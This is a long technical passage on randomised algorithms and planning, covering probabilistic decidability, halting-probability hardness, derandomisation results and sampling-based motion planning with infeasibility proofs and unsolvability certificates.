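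In 1963, Gerald Sacks proved a related theorem about oracles, which are infinite sequences of digits that a program may consult at any position. If, with positive probability, a random oracle enables some program to decide a class, then the class is decidable without an oracle. The program may depend on the oracle, but there are only countably many programs, so a single program must work with positive probability. The argument about openings then applies to that program.

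Phillips objects in *Computability and Probabilistic machines* that an infinite sequence of fair coin tosses is uncomputable with probability one, so a machine that copies its tosses does something no deterministic machine can. The observation is correct but does not contradict the theorems, because a program that decides plan existence must produce one particular sequence of answers. The copying machine prints a different sequence on every run, and the probability that it prints a sequence chosen in advance is zero.

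### Coins with an uncomputable bias

The simulation has to calculate how likely each sequence of tosses is. It can do this for a coin that lands heads with probability 1/3, or with any other probability p whose digits a program can compute. De Leeuw and colleagues proved that the theorem fails for every p whose digits no program can compute, because a machine with such a coin can list some set that no deterministic machine can list.

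The reason is that the coin's bias can encode the answers. Suppose all programs are numbered, and the n-th decimal digit of p, the probability of heads, is 6 if program n halts and 3 if it does not. An algorithm can then decide whether program n halts by tossing the coin many times and reading the n-th digit of the proportion of heads. The later digits of p are all 3s and 6s, which keeps p far enough from any value where the n-th digit changes that an estimate within a third of 10⁻ⁿ is accurate enough. By a standard bound, 22,500 tosses give the first digit correctly with probability at least 99%, and each further digit takes 100 times as many. This procedure always halts, and it satisfies the majority promise for the halting problem.

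Randomness contributes nothing here, since a tape containing the digits of p would work better. Nobody could confirm by tossing a physical coin that its bias was uncomputable, because any finite record of tosses is also consistent with a computable bias.

### A program that outputs "no plan" at once

Conditional accuracy sounds almost as good as the majority promise, but it can hold for plan existence even where the problem is undecidable. Take the following program, with ε = 0.01:

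- With probability ε, output "no plan" at once, without looking at the task.
- Otherwise, try all action sequences in order of length, and output "plan" if one of them is a plan.

| Task | Outputs "plan" | Outputs "no plan" | Runs forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| solvable | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 |
| unsolvable | 0 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

On a solvable task, the program always halts, and its answer is right with probability 0.99. On an unsolvable task, it halts with probability only 0.01, but its answer is always right when it does. So on every task, given that the program halts, its answer is right with probability at least 0.99.

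Yet its "no plan" answer gives no information about whether a plan exists, because the program is equally likely to give it either way. Someone who thought a task had a 30% chance of being solvable should still think so after seeing that answer. Suppose a user runs the program on 500 solvable and 500 unsolvable tasks. On average, it outputs "plan" for 495 solvable tasks and "no plan" for 5 tasks of each kind, and it never halts on the remaining 495 unsolvable tasks. Half of the "no plan" answers are wrong. The user needs to know how likely a task is to be unsolvable given the answer, but the promise only covers how likely the answer is to be right given the task.

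Deterministic planning has a similar problem. Jonsson, Haslum and Bäckström, in *Towards Efficient Universal Planning*, call a planner rejection-complete if it eventually rejects every unsolvable task. They point out that this property is useless by itself, since a planner that rejects every task has it.

### Why repetition does not help

The usual way to make a randomised algorithm more reliable is to repeat it. If a program always halts and is wrong with probability at most 1/3, the majority answer of 101 independent runs is wrong with probability below 0.4%. None of the obvious ways to repeat the "no plan" program gives a similar improvement.

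Taking the first answer from 100 parallel runs makes a false "no plan" more likely. The chance that at least one run outputs "no plan" at once is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, about 63%, even for solvable tasks. Waiting for a majority of the runs to agree rarely gives a "no plan", since more than half of them would have to output it by chance. Even then, the answer is not evidence that the task is unsolvable, because the number of runs that output "no plan" has the same distribution for solvable and unsolvable tasks. Ignoring every "no plan" and waiting for a run to output "plan" is the same as the original search for a plan.

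A cleverer way of combining runs cannot decide an undecidable class of tasks either. If some method gave the right answer with probability above ½ on every task, simulating it on every possible sequence of coin flips would give a deterministic decision procedure, which cannot exist for an undecidable class.

Conditional accuracy is enough to make the class decidable if the program's halting probability h is above ε/(1 − ε) on every instance. The right answer then has probability at least (1 − ε)h, which is more than ε, and the wrong answer has probability at most εh, which is no more than ε. A deterministic simulation can therefore decide each instance by outputting the first answer whose accumulated probability exceeds ε. For ε = 0.01, the threshold for h is about 0.0101. The "no plan" program halts on unsolvable tasks with probability 0.01, just below this threshold.

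### How hard it is to determine whether a randomised program halts

One can ask whether an algorithm could check a promise about a program's halting. The promise might be that the program halts with probability above a given fraction q, that it halts with probability one, or that its expected running time is finite.

A program can halt with probability one and still have an infinite expected running time. For example, a program might toss a coin until it gets heads, then do nothing for 2ᵏ steps before halting, where k is the number of tosses. The probability of exactly k tosses is 2⁻ᵏ, so the idle steps for each k add 2⁻ᵏ · 2ᵏ = 1 to the expected time, and the sum over all k is infinite.

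*On the Hardness of Almost-Sure Termination* (Kaminski and Katoen, 2015) determines how undecidable these questions are. We can compare them by asking what a program could do with the help of a hypothetical device that correctly answers whether any ordinary program halts. No program can do this on its own.

| Question | Without the device | With the device | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the halting probability on this input above q? | semi-decidable | decidable | Σ₁ |
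| Is the expected time on this input finite? | not semi-decidable | semi-decidable | Σ₂ |
| Is the halting probability on this input one? | not semi-decidable | only the "no" cases are semi-decidable | Π₂ |
| Is the expected time finite on every input? | not semi-decidable | not semi-decidable, nor are the "no" cases | Π₃ |

The names of the levels come from logic. As *Analyzing Expected Outcomes and Almost-Sure Termination of Probabilistic Programs is Hard* (2014) explains, the number in each name counts the alternating "there is" and "for every" phrases in front of a statement that a program can check. Σ means the series starts with "there is", and Π means it starts with "for every". Each question in the table is as hard as any at its level.

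The halting probability is above q exactly when, for some number n, more than a fraction q of all sequences of n tosses lead to a halt within n steps. A program can search for such an n, and the device can determine whether the search will succeed.

If the expected time is finite, there is a bound c such that, for every n, the first n steps contribute at most c to it. A program with the device can try c = 1, 2, 3 and so on, each time using the device to check whether a search for an n that breaks the bound would halt. The program stops if it finds a bound that holds, but if the expected time is infinite, it tries larger bounds forever.

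For a randomised algorithm to halt with probability one, the fraction of its runs that have halted must eventually exceed each of the infinitely many limits ½, ⅔, ¾ and so on. A program with the device can discover that one of these limits is never passed, but it can't check them all.

Deciding whether a randomised program halts with probability one is at least as hard as deciding whether an ordinary program Q halts on every input. Given Q, a randomised program can toss a coin until it gets heads, count the tosses, and run Q on that number. Every positive integer comes up with positive probability, so the randomised program halts with probability one if and only if Q halts on every positive integer.

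Kaminski and Katoen's proof for finite expected time uses long pauses. Their program runs Q on one input after another, one step per round, and flips a coin after each round to decide whether to continue. Whenever Q halts on an input in round x, the program pauses for 2ˣ steps before starting the next input. The program reaches round x with probability about 2⁻ˣ, so each pause adds about one step to the expected time. If Q halts on every input, there are infinitely many possible pauses and the expected time is infinite. If Q runs forever on some input, the program never gets past that input, so there are finitely many pauses and the expected time is finite.

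Deciding whether an ordinary program halts on a given input is a Σ₁ problem, while deciding whether it halts on every input is a harder, Π₂ problem. Kaminski and Katoen found that deciding whether a randomised program halts with probability one is at the same level for one input as for all inputs. The one-input question already begins with "for every", so adding "for every input" does not add another alternation of quantifiers.

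### Almost every instance

The guarantees above are for a fixed instance and an algorithm that flips random coins. Another option is to run a deterministic algorithm on an instance chosen at random. The algorithm may then fail on some instances, provided they are rare.

In 2006 Joel David Hamkins and Alexei Miasnikov proved that the halting problem is decidable in this sense for one standard kind of Turing machine. Their algorithm never gives a wrong answer, and the proportion of n-state machines for which it gives an answer tends to one as n grows. The tape of these machines has a left edge, where the head starts, and extends infinitely to the right. A machine whose head moves off the edge stops computing but does not count as having halted.

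The proof works because most of these machines soon break down. In a randomly chosen table, half of the entries move the head left and half move it right. As long as the machine keeps entering new states, each step uses a new entry, so the head follows a random walk. Such a walk eventually falls off the edge with probability one, and it does so within 100 steps with probability 92%. A machine with a million states has at most about a 0.5% chance of repeating a state in that time, so watching for 100 steps is enough to answer the question for more than 91% of these machines. Hamkins and Miasnikov's algorithm runs each machine until it breaks down, halts or repeats a state, and gives an answer in the first two cases.

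This result depends heavily on the machine model. If the tape is endless in both directions, there is no edge to fall off and the proof fails. For some programming languages, the result is false. Suppose a language ignores everything after an end marker. Suppose also that an algorithm A decides whether programs halt, never gives a wrong answer, and answers for a proportion of programs that tends to one as their length grows. Take any program p that is k characters long, including its marker, in an alphabet of 64 characters. The copies of p with different text after the marker make up at least a fraction 64⁻ᵏ of all programs of any greater length. For long enough programs, A leaves less than this fraction unanswered, so it must answer for at least one copy of p. Running A on all the copies in parallel would therefore decide whether p halts, for every p, which is impossible.

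The same argument applies to planning tasks if their descriptions may end with comments. Alexander Rybalov proved in 2007 that, even for the original machines, the proportion of cases a correct algorithm leaves unanswered cannot shrink exponentially fast.

An algorithm that decides almost all instances may also fail on a particular one. Most of the machines that Hamkins and Miasnikov's algorithm handles break down before they compute anything, and people don't choose the programs or planning tasks they write at random. If a deterministic algorithm fails on a task, running it again produces the same failure, whereas a new run of a randomised algorithm uses new coin tosses.

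### Randomness and memory

For decidable problems, coins might still save memory or time. With polynomial memory, they do not enlarge the class of problems that an algorithm can solve. A program with this much memory can make exponentially many tosses, so a simulation cannot write a whole series down. It can use the midpoint recursion from the proof of Bylander's theorem instead. Let P(s, t, k) be the probability that the program, starting in configuration s, is in configuration t after 2ᵏ steps. Then

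P(s, t, k) = Σ P(s, m, k − 1) · P(m, t, k − 1),

where the sum runs over all configurations m. The original recursion looked for a single midpoint that works, and this one adds up the probabilities of all of them. It can reuse the same memory for each midpoint, and rounding the numbers to polynomially many digits keeps the error small. This handles programs that run for at most exponentially many steps. Allan Borodin, Stephen Cook and Nicholas Pippenger showed in 1983 that the square of the original memory is enough even without a time limit. In finite worlds, then, a randomised planner with polynomial memory can decide nothing that a deterministic one cannot.

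The question was much harder for logarithmic memory, which has room for a few counters and positions in the input but not for a copy of it. The class L contains the problems that deterministic programs can solve with this much memory, and RL and BPL contain those that randomised programs can solve with it in polynomial time. RL programs can err only when the right answer is "yes", while BPL programs can err in both cases. OpenAI's models proved in 2026 that L = RL = BPL, so randomness does not let programs decide more problems here either. *Open No More* (2026), a post on Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch's blog Computational Complexity, lists the proof among 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released in October.

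According to *What the Machine Invented* (2026), the best earlier simulation, by William Hoza, needed memory on the order of log^(3/2) n / √(log log n) for inputs of length n. A randomised program with logarithmic memory has only polynomially many configurations, so its chance of success can be found by solving a system of linear equations. The new proof transforms this system in stages. Each stage greatly reduces the largest transition probability and at most doubles the number of configurations involved. After about log n stages, all the remaining transition probabilities are small. The earlier approach used its extra memory to store a hierarchy of seeds for generating artificial coin tosses, which the new method does not need. OpenAI later released a proof of the equality in Lean, for machines that halt in polynomial time on every sequence of tosses.

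That condition matters. Hoza, in *Recent Progress on Derandomizing Space-Bounded Computation*, likewise states the conjecture L = BPL for algorithms that halt. Without a time limit, randomised programs with logarithmic memory can solve every problem in NL, also called NLOGSPACE, the class for programs that guess. A typical problem in NL is whether a network of N points, with at most two one-way links out of each, contains a route from a start to a goal. A randomised program can answer it as follows:

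1. Start at the starting point and follow randomly chosen links for up to N steps. Output "yes" on reaching the goal.
2. Otherwise, toss a coin N + 7 times. If every toss comes up heads, output "no".
3. If not, return to step 1.

If a route exists, each walk finds it with probability at least 2⁻ᴺ. Step 2 ends the search with probability 2⁻⁽ᴺ⁺⁷⁾, which is at least 128 times smaller, so the program wrongly outputs "no" with probability below 1%. If no route exists, it eventually outputs "no" with probability one. The program stores only a position in the network and some small counters, but its expected running time can be exponential. Counting 2ᴺ failed walks would take N bits of memory, which is too much, so the program instead stops when it flips a rare run of heads.

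Like the program that outputs "no plan" at once, this program outputs "no" by chance, without proof. Its "no" is informative because, if a route exists, the program is far more likely to find it than to output "no" first. The program can ensure this because the size of the network gives a lower limit on a walk's chance of success. In a class where plan existence is undecidable, no algorithm can calculate such a limit for every solvable task. If one could, the simulation of all coin series could use the limit to determine when to stop looking for a plan.

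### Randomness and time

BPP is the class of problems that a randomised program can solve in polynomial time with an error probability of at most 1/3 on every input. It contains P and lies within PSPACE, because a deterministic program can try every possible sequence of coin tosses one at a time, reusing the same memory, and count how often each answer occurs.

No randomised polynomial-time algorithm can decide plan existence for action schemas with delete effects. The problem is EXPSPACE-complete, and EXPSPACE is strictly larger than PSPACE, which contains BPP. This argument does not cover planning with uncertain effects and full observation, which is EXPTIME-complete, because nobody appears to have proved that BPP differs from EXPTIME.

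For plain facts and definite effects, a randomised polynomial-time algorithm is unlikely but not impossible. The evidence comes from a theorem that *Complexity and Lean* (Computational Complexity, 2026) attributes to Clemens Lautemann. Suppose a randomised program uses m tosses and repetition has reduced its error to 2⁻ⁿ. If the right answer is "yes", nearly every series of tosses leads to "yes", so there is a list of m series z₁, …, zₘ such that, for every series y, at least one zᵢ ⊕ y leads to "yes". Here ⊕ flips the tosses in y where zᵢ has a 1. If the right answer is "no", at most 2⁻ⁿ of the series lead to "yes". Their m shifts cover at most m · 2⁻ⁿ of all series, which is less than one for long enough inputs, so no such list exists.

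Every problem in BPP has the form "there is a short text x such that, for every short text y, a quick check of x and y succeeds". If plan existence for plain facts were in BPP, every problem in PSPACE would also have this form, which few complexity theorists believe.

Lautemann's theorem also implies that if P = NP, then P = BPP, because a program could then resolve both the "there is" and the "for every" in polynomial time. A proof that P ≠ BPP would therefore prove P ≠ NP, which was still open when Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) appeared on 3 December. Most theorists expect that P = BPP, but this also seems to be unproved, and *OpenAI Math* (2026), a list of the theoretical results in the October release, does not include it.

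Random choices can help in testing whether an algebraic formula equals zero for all values of its variables. Multiplying the formula out can produce exponentially many terms. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) mentions a randomised method that substitutes random numbers for the variables and checks whether the result is zero. If the formula is not always zero and has degree d, random values from a set of r numbers give zero with probability at most d/r. For degree 100 and values from 1 to 10,000, that is at most 1%. If P = BPP, a deterministic polynomial-time test also exists.

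Researchers have been replacing other randomised algorithms with deterministic ones, one by one. The October release includes a deterministic method for factorising polynomials over prime fields. In November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a deterministic linear-time algorithm for finding the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects a network. Aaronson notes that only randomised algorithms had run in linear time before, and that AI generated the main ideas.

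Jonsson and colleagues found a use for randomness in universal plans, which choose each action from the current state instead of fixing a sequence in advance. A universal plan can be a huge table that is quick to consult, or a small program that may take exponential time to choose each action. They proved that no universal plan can be both small and quick for all STRIPS tasks and still guarantee reaching the goal whenever it is reachable, unless there is a collapse of the polynomial hierarchy, a series of complexity classes that begins with P and NP.

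Randomisation does not remove this obstacle in general. However, for a restricted class of tasks that is still PSPACE-complete, Jonsson and colleagues constructed randomised universal plans that are small and choose each action quickly, with a definition of completeness that allows for chance. Reaching the goal can still take a very large number of actions. When they compared their randomised planner, Stocplan, with the deterministic planner Graphplan, neither was consistently faster, and no single feature of a set of tasks reliably predicted Stocplan's performance.

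## Random search in motion planning

Robotics relies on random search more than most other areas of planning. The basic task is to move a robot from one place to another without hitting anything, and many robots do this with programs that try random positions until they find a path. An exact algorithm can decide whether a path exists, but it is far too slow, so robots use random search instead. Randomness makes the search faster, but it cannot make an undecidable question decidable.

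A configuration is a list of numbers that fixes the position of every part of the robot. A sofa on a flat floor needs three numbers, two for its location and one for the direction it faces. An arm with six joints needs six angles. The configuration space has one dimension for each number, so each configuration is a single point in it. Configurations in which the robot overlaps an obstacle form the obstacle region, and the rest form free space. A path exists exactly when the start and the goal lie in the same connected piece of free space.

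### Exact methods

A search cannot list all configurations, because there are infinitely many. If polynomials describe the shapes of the robot and the obstacles, however, they also describe the obstacle region, with the sine and cosine of each joint angle as variables. Jacob Schwartz and Micha Sharir used this in 1983 to decide whether a path exists:

1. Write the conditions for a collision as polynomial equations and inequalities.
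2. Divide the configuration space into finitely many cells such that no polynomial changes sign within a cell. Each cell then lies entirely in free space or entirely in the obstacle region.
3. Link neighbouring free cells to form a graph.
4. Search the graph from the start's cell. Output "yes" if the search reaches the goal's cell and "no" otherwise.

The number of cells can grow doubly exponentially with the number of dimensions. For example, if ten polynomials produced 10 to the power 2ᵈ cells in d dimensions, a six-joint arm would require 10⁶⁴ cells. John Canny's roadmap method, from the late 1980s, takes only singly exponential time. It builds a network of curves with exactly one connected part in each connected piece of free space, then links the start and the goal to it.

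Canny also proved that the problem is in PSPACE. As *Lower bounds for motion planning* recounts, John Reif showed in 1979 that it is PSPACE-hard. In Reif's proof, a robot with many linked parts moves through a system of tunnels, and its movements simulate a Turing machine. Motion planning is therefore as hard as plan existence in finite worlds, although its space is infinite. The difficulty comes from the number of moving parts. With a fixed number of joints, the exact methods take time polynomial in the number of obstacles, but the exponents are too large for the methods to be practical for most real arms.

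### Growing a random tree

The rapidly exploring random tree (RRT), which Steven LaValle and James Kuffner developed around 2000, is one of the most widely used sampling planners. It works as follows:

1. Start a tree that contains only the start configuration.
2. Pick a random configuration anywhere in the space.
3. Find the configuration in the tree that is nearest to it.
4. Move from there in a straight line towards the random configuration, for at most a fixed distance η.
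5. If this short line is free of collisions, add its end to the tree. Otherwise, discard it.
6. Stop if the new configuration is in the goal region. If not, return to step 2.

The planner only needs a test for whether the robot collides with anything in a given configuration, not a description of the obstacle region. This test takes little computation even for an arm with many joints. The tree spreads quickly because, for most samples from unexplored space, the nearest configuration in the tree is at its edges.

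A probabilistic roadmap (PRM) planner scatters random samples over the whole free space and links nearby ones wherever the line between them is free. It can reuse this network for many different starts and goals. Kavraki and Latombe, in *Probabilistic Roadmaps for Robot Path Planning*, report success with robots that have 3 to 16 degrees of freedom (dimensions of the configuration space).

### The chance of missing a passage

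A planner is probabilistically complete if, whenever a path exists, its chance of finding one approaches one as it runs longer. Kleinbort, Solovey and colleagues (2018) prove in *Probabilistic completeness of RRT for geometric and kinodynamic planning with forward propagation* that RRT has this property if some path has positive clearance. A path has clearance δ if every configuration within distance δ of it is free. A peg that fits its hole exactly has no clearance, and random samples would hit the one correct line with probability zero.

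Suppose there is a path of length L with clearance δ, the goal region extends at least δ around the path's end, and η is at least δ. The proof runs as follows:

1. Mark points along the path at intervals of δ/5, which gives m = 5L/δ intervals. Draw a ball of radius δ/5 around each point.
2. Suppose the tree already has a configuration v in the ball around one point x, and the next sample s falls in the ball around the next point y. The distances from v to x, from x to y and from y to s are each at most δ/5, so s is at most 3δ/5 from v.
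3. The configuration in the tree that is nearest to s may not be v, but it is also at most 3δ/5 from s. Since s is at most 2δ/5 from x, this nearest configuration is within δ of x. Everything within δ of x is free, including the straight line to s, so the planner adds s to the tree.
4. Each sample therefore takes the tree into the next ball with probability at least p, the fraction of the configuration space that one ball fills. After m such successes, the tree has reached the goal.

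The planner can fail after k samples only if fewer than m of them were successes. The probability of this is at most

Σ C(k, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ᵏ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from 0 to m − 1,

where C(k, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the k samples. For large k, this falls exponentially.

For example, a point robot must cross a unit square through a passage of width 0.2, along a path of length 1. The clearance is 0.1, so m = 50 and p = π · 0.02², about 1 in 800. Fifty successes take about 40,000 samples on average, and with 54,000 samples the chance of failure is about 1%. The next table gives the number of samples needed for a 1% chance of failure in spaces of different dimensions, with the same path length.

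| Dimensions | Clearance 0.1 | Clearance 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 54,000 | 400,000 |
| 3 | 2 million | 30 million |
| 6 | 2 × 10¹¹ | 2 × 10¹³ |

Real planners usually need far fewer samples, because the proof counts only progress from one ball to the next along a single path. *Analysis of Probabilistic Roadmaps for Path Planning* (Kavraki, Kolountzakis and Latombe, 1998) likewise relates a roadmap's chance of failure to the path's length, its distance from obstacles and the number of samples.

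In *Towards Practical Finite Sample Bounds for Motion Planning in TAMP*, Shaw, Curtis and colleagues (2024) derive a sample bound that does not depend on the path's length. If every free configuration has a sample within distance α, a roadmap that links all samples up to 4α apart finds a path whenever one with clearance 2α exists. They then calculate how many random samples are likely to cover the space this densely.

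The roadmap tests used two boxes with sides of length 1, joined by a narrow hallway. In the following results, the clearance is 0.125 and each percentage comes from 100 runs. The roadmaps linked each sample to its 32 nearest neighbours, and the bound is only a guide for that rule.

| Dimensions | Success with 100 samples | Success with 1,000 samples | Samples by the bound, for 1% failure |
|---|---|---|---|
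| 2 | 100% | not tested | 18,600 |
| 3 | 58% | 99% | 324,000 |
| 4 | 9% | 60% | 6.4 million |
| 5 | 2% | 2% | 133 million |
| 6 | 0% | 0% | 2.9 billion |

The bound is much too high in two and three dimensions, partly because it requires dense samples throughout the boxes, where the planner doesn't need them. In six dimensions, however, no run found the hallway.

### When there is no path

The results would look the same if the six-dimensional hallway were blocked. RRT's loop ends only when the tree reaches the goal, so if no path exists, it runs until someone stops it. *An Incremental Sampling and Segmentation-Based Approach for Motion Planning Infeasibility* (Thomas, Mastrogiovanni and Baglietto, 2025) points out that a timeout therefore does not guarantee that there is no path.

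A long failed search is still evidence against wide passages. In the two-dimensional example, if 54,000 samples have not produced a path, there is probably no path of length 1 with clearance 0.1, since the planner would have found one with probability 99%. But with clearance 0.01, by the same calculation, the planner could need about 40 million samples on average, so failing after 54,000 is only weak evidence against such a path, and no number of failed samples can rule out paths of every clearance.

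One practical response is to ask only whether there is a path the robot could use. Shaw and colleagues suggest setting a minimum passage width based on how accurately the robot can follow a path, and stopping once the planner has searched for passages of that width. If the planner has found no path by then, there is probably none the robot could use.

This matters most in task and motion planning, where one planner chooses steps such as "put the cup on the shelf" and a motion planner searches for movements to carry them out. If a movement is impossible, the first planner should try different steps, but the motion planner may never detect this. In the basic planner that Shaw and colleagues describe, a plan with an impossible movement stays in the queue forever.

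### Proving that no path exists

A closed surface can prove that there is no path if it lies entirely in the obstacle region and has the start on one side and the goal on the other. Any path would have to cross it and so collide with something. Li and Dantam (2024), in *Scaling Motion Planning Infeasibility Proofs*, search for such a barrier while a roadmap planner searches for a path:

1. Divide the planner's samples into those it can connect to the goal and all the others.
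2. Train a classifier, a program that learns to separate two groups of points. The boundary it learns is a candidate barrier.
3. Cover the boundary with a fine mesh and test points on it for collisions.
4. If every tested point is in the obstacle region, output "no path". Otherwise, give the free points to the planner as new samples and return to step 1.

Running both searches together is like the decision procedure that alternates between a program for yes-instances and one for no-instances. Either search can fail to finish if it has too little room. For example, a learned surface may never fit inside a very thin barrier.

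On a graphics processor, the method took 8 and 22 seconds on average in two scenes with five-joint arms, and about 58 seconds in each of two scenes with six joints. Li and Dantam expect it to handle seven joints on more powerful hardware but did not test this. The method considers only geometry and assumes a Euclidean configuration space, which is reasonable for joints with limited ranges.

Thomas and colleagues use a grid instead. Their program first treats every cell as free, then samples configurations and blocks the cells where the robot collides. If the third link of an arm hits something, the program can block every cell with the same first three joint angles, because the later joints don't move that link. After each round, it checks whether the blocked cells separate the start from the goal.

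This took 0.6 to 136 seconds with four joints and 6 to 364 seconds with five, on an ordinary laptop. With five joints and steps of 5°, the grid has 72⁵ cells, nearly two billion. For two arms, one with six joints and one with seven, the third link caused the obstruction, so a grid for the first three joints was enough and the program finished in under 50 seconds. Finding such a reduction automatically remains a problem.

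The answer depends on the grid's step size. In one example with a two-joint arm, steps of 10° gave the right answer, but steps of 30° merged separate regions and made an impossible movement look possible. Thomas and colleagues propose steps small enough that no part of the robot can jump over an obstacle or across a gap between two obstacles. However, this rule uses the width of the gap without subtracting the width of the robot. A robot 9.9 cm wide has only a millimetre to spare in a 10 cm gap, so a search on a grid that meets the rule could miss the passage and wrongly output "no".

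The newest method, presented in *Towards Kinematic Actionable Infeasibility Detection in Motion Planning* (Rath, Jindal and Thomas, 2026), follows the surfaces of the actual obstacles in configuration space. It first draws a straight line from start to goal. If no path exists, this line must cross the surfaces that separate them. The program follows these surfaces outwards from the crossings, then counts how often a ray from each configuration crosses them. An odd number means the configuration is inside. The program also identifies the obstacles that form the barrier, so a robot could try moving one of them.

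| Method | Joints | Time in seconds | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 4 | 0.6–136 | laptop processor |
| Grid | 5 | 6–364 | laptop processor |
| Learned barrier | 5 | 8–22 | graphics processor, 12 GB |
| Learned barrier | 6 | 58–59 | graphics processor, 12 GB |
| Obstacle surfaces | 4 | 3–7 | graphics processor, 8 GB |
| Obstacle surfaces | 5 | 82–261 | graphics processor, 8 GB |

These times are only roughly comparable because the scenes differ. Rath and colleagues found their method faster than an earlier version of the learned barrier, but they did not compare it with the 2024 version. With six joints, their method ran out of memory after 10 to 15 rounds. A mesh that is too coarse can also make a narrow passage appear closed, which led to a false "no" in one of their tests.

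An older method by McCarthy, Bretl and Hutchinson gives a firmer guarantee. It measures how deeply the robot overlaps an obstacle and uses this to find balls of configurations that must all collide. A barrier made of such balls has no gaps at any resolution, but the method works only in three dimensions or fewer.

Checking these programs on scenes with many joints is also hard. Thomas et al. and Rath et al. both chose test scenes where a sampling planner had found no path after at least 30 minutes. The answers they count as correct are therefore based on timeouts, although many of the scenes, such as an arm reaching into a closed-off frame, also look impossible.

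### Grasping and pushing objects

If a robot can move objects, the configuration must include their positions. Most curves in this larger space are useless, because objects do not move by themselves. A valid plan alternates between moving the robot alone and moving it with an object in its grip.

Gordon Wilfong proved in 1988 that manipulation planning is decidable when there are finitely many possible grasps. A 1992 proof allowed a continuous range of grasps but only one object, and the two-object case stayed open for another two decades. Vendittelli, Laumond and Mishra (2018), in *Decidability in Robot Manipulation Planning*, extended the result to any number of objects. *Sampling-Based Methods for Factored Task and Motion Planning* (2018) credits a 2016 paper with proving decidability for task and motion planning with grasps in general.

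The main step is to replace paths on which the robot slides around an object while both are moving. A robot with a rigid grip can't follow such a path, but it can approximate one by repeatedly carrying the object a short way, letting go and gripping it at a slightly different point. If the steps are small enough, the robot and object stay close enough to the original path to avoid collisions. An algorithm can therefore treat each connected region of grasps as one node in a finite graph, and link two nodes when the robot can move alone from one region to the other. With several objects, the algorithm must divide the regions further, because objects the robot isn't holding have to stay still.

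Vendittelli and colleagues prove this for a robot that moves in the plane without turning, and argue more briefly that the result extends to jointed robots and three dimensions. The shapes must have polynomial descriptions, and small movements must be able to take the robot and the objects it touches in every direction. The proof does not settle cases that lack this second property.

Pushing is often irreversible, since a robot that pushes a box into a corner may be unable to get it out again. On a finite grid the problem is still decidable, because there are only finitely many arrangements. According to *Pushing Blocks*, puzzles of this kind are NP-hard and in PSPACE, whatever the exact rules. For objects that slide freely, friction can make the problem undecidable. John Reif and Zheng Sun proved in 2003 that a fixed number of rigid parts in frictional contact can simulate any Turing machine.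 The parts' exact positions serve as memory, much as water levels can in a hybrid system.

### Robots with momentum

A fast car cannot stop instantly or move sideways, so it may be unable to follow a collision-free path in configuration space. A barrier still proves that no drivable path exists, since crossing it would cause a collision at any speed, but the absence of a barrier no longer proves that there is a drivable path.

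RRT can handle such robots by choosing a random control, such as a steering angle and an engine force, and simulating it for a random length of time. However, Tobias Kunz and Mike Stilman showed in 2014 that a version that uses a fixed time step and always picks the control that ends nearest to the sample is not probabilistically complete.

Kleinbort and colleagues' 2018 proof of completeness for random controls and durations assumes that a small change in state or control has only a proportionally small effect on the robot's rate of change. The proof mistakenly requires e^(Kτ) · δ to be smaller than 2δ/5, where τ is the duration of a short movement and K measures how quickly nearby states can drift apart. This is impossible because e^(Kτ) is at least 1. Letting the balls grow along the path repairs the argument. The tree contains the exact start, so the first ball can be tiny, and each later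 ball can be larger by a constant factor without the last one exceeding the clearance.

Exact algorithms exist for some robots of this kind. A slow car with a reverse gear can follow any free path as closely as necessary by manoeuvring back and forth, so the purely geometric methods apply. John Canny, Ashutosh Rege and John Reif gave an exact algorithm in 1991 for a point in the plane with limits on its speed and acceleration. With more general equations of motion, the set of states that a robot can reach may have no polynomial description, in which case Schwartz and Sharir's method cannot divide it into cells.

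## Checking a plan and certifying that none exists

When a planner outputs a plan, anyone can check it by running it from the start state and seeing whether it reaches the goal. A report that no plan exists cannot be checked this way, and it might be the result of an exhaustive search, a programming error or a guess. To discourage guessing, a 2016 competition for detecting unsolvable tasks disqualified a planner from a whole domain (a family of related tasks) if it wrongly reported one of the tasks as unsolvable (Eriksson, Röger and Helmert, *Unsolvability Certificates for Classical Planning*, 2017). At that time, no tool could independently verify a report of unsolvability.

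### Plan validators

A plan validator is a program that checks a plan by running it step by step. Some researchers write their own, as in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026), but many use VAL, which Howey and Long released in 2003. If a plan is invalid, VAL reports the first step that fails and which of its preconditions are unmet.

Checking a plan takes time proportional to its length, so it is impractical for exponentially long plans such as the one for the 60-digit counter.

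When a plan must follow a task hierarchy, the validator must confirm both that the actions can be executed and that some choice of methods produces them. When jobs can overlap, their actions may be mixed together. If a plan has 20 actions and each could belong to either of two jobs, there are 2²⁰ ways to divide them, more than a million. Gregor Behnke, Daniel Höller and Susanne Biundo showed in 2015 that checking an action sequence against a task hierarchy is NP-complete. The check becomes easy again if the planner also outputs a record of the methods it used and the job each action came from.

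Validators can contain errors too. In 2018 Mohammad Abdulaziz and Peter Lammich used a theorem prover, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to write a validator and prove that its code matches a formal definition of a valid plan. According to a talk by Eriksson, Röger and Helmert (2020), this work showed that VAL and another validator, INVAL, still had bugs in unusual cases. Abdulaziz and Lukas Koller later verified a validator for plans whose actions take time.

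### A set of states that no action leaves

In motion planning, a barrier of colliding configurations proves that there is no path. The counterpart for tasks made of facts and actions is an inductive certificate, a set of states with three properties:

1. The start state is in the set.
2. No goal state is in the set.
3. Applying any applicable action to a state in the set gives another state in the set.

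If such a set exists, the task has no plan, because every sequence of actions from the start stays inside the set and so never reaches a goal state. Conversely, every unsolvable task has such a set, namely all the states reachable from the start.

In the example of the delivery robot and the locked lab, the robot starts in the corridor, the parcel is in the office, and no action lets the robot enter the lab. The set of all states in which the parcel is not in the lab is not a valid certificate. It contains the start and excludes the goal, but it fails the third test because it includes a state in which the robot is in the lab holding the parcel, and putting the parcel down there leads out of the set.

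A smaller set works, namely the states in which neither the robot nor the parcel is in the lab. Only moving into the lab or putting the parcel down there could lead out of this set. No action moves the robot into the lab, and it can't put the parcel down there without being there first. The set is therefore closed under every action, and the task has no plan.

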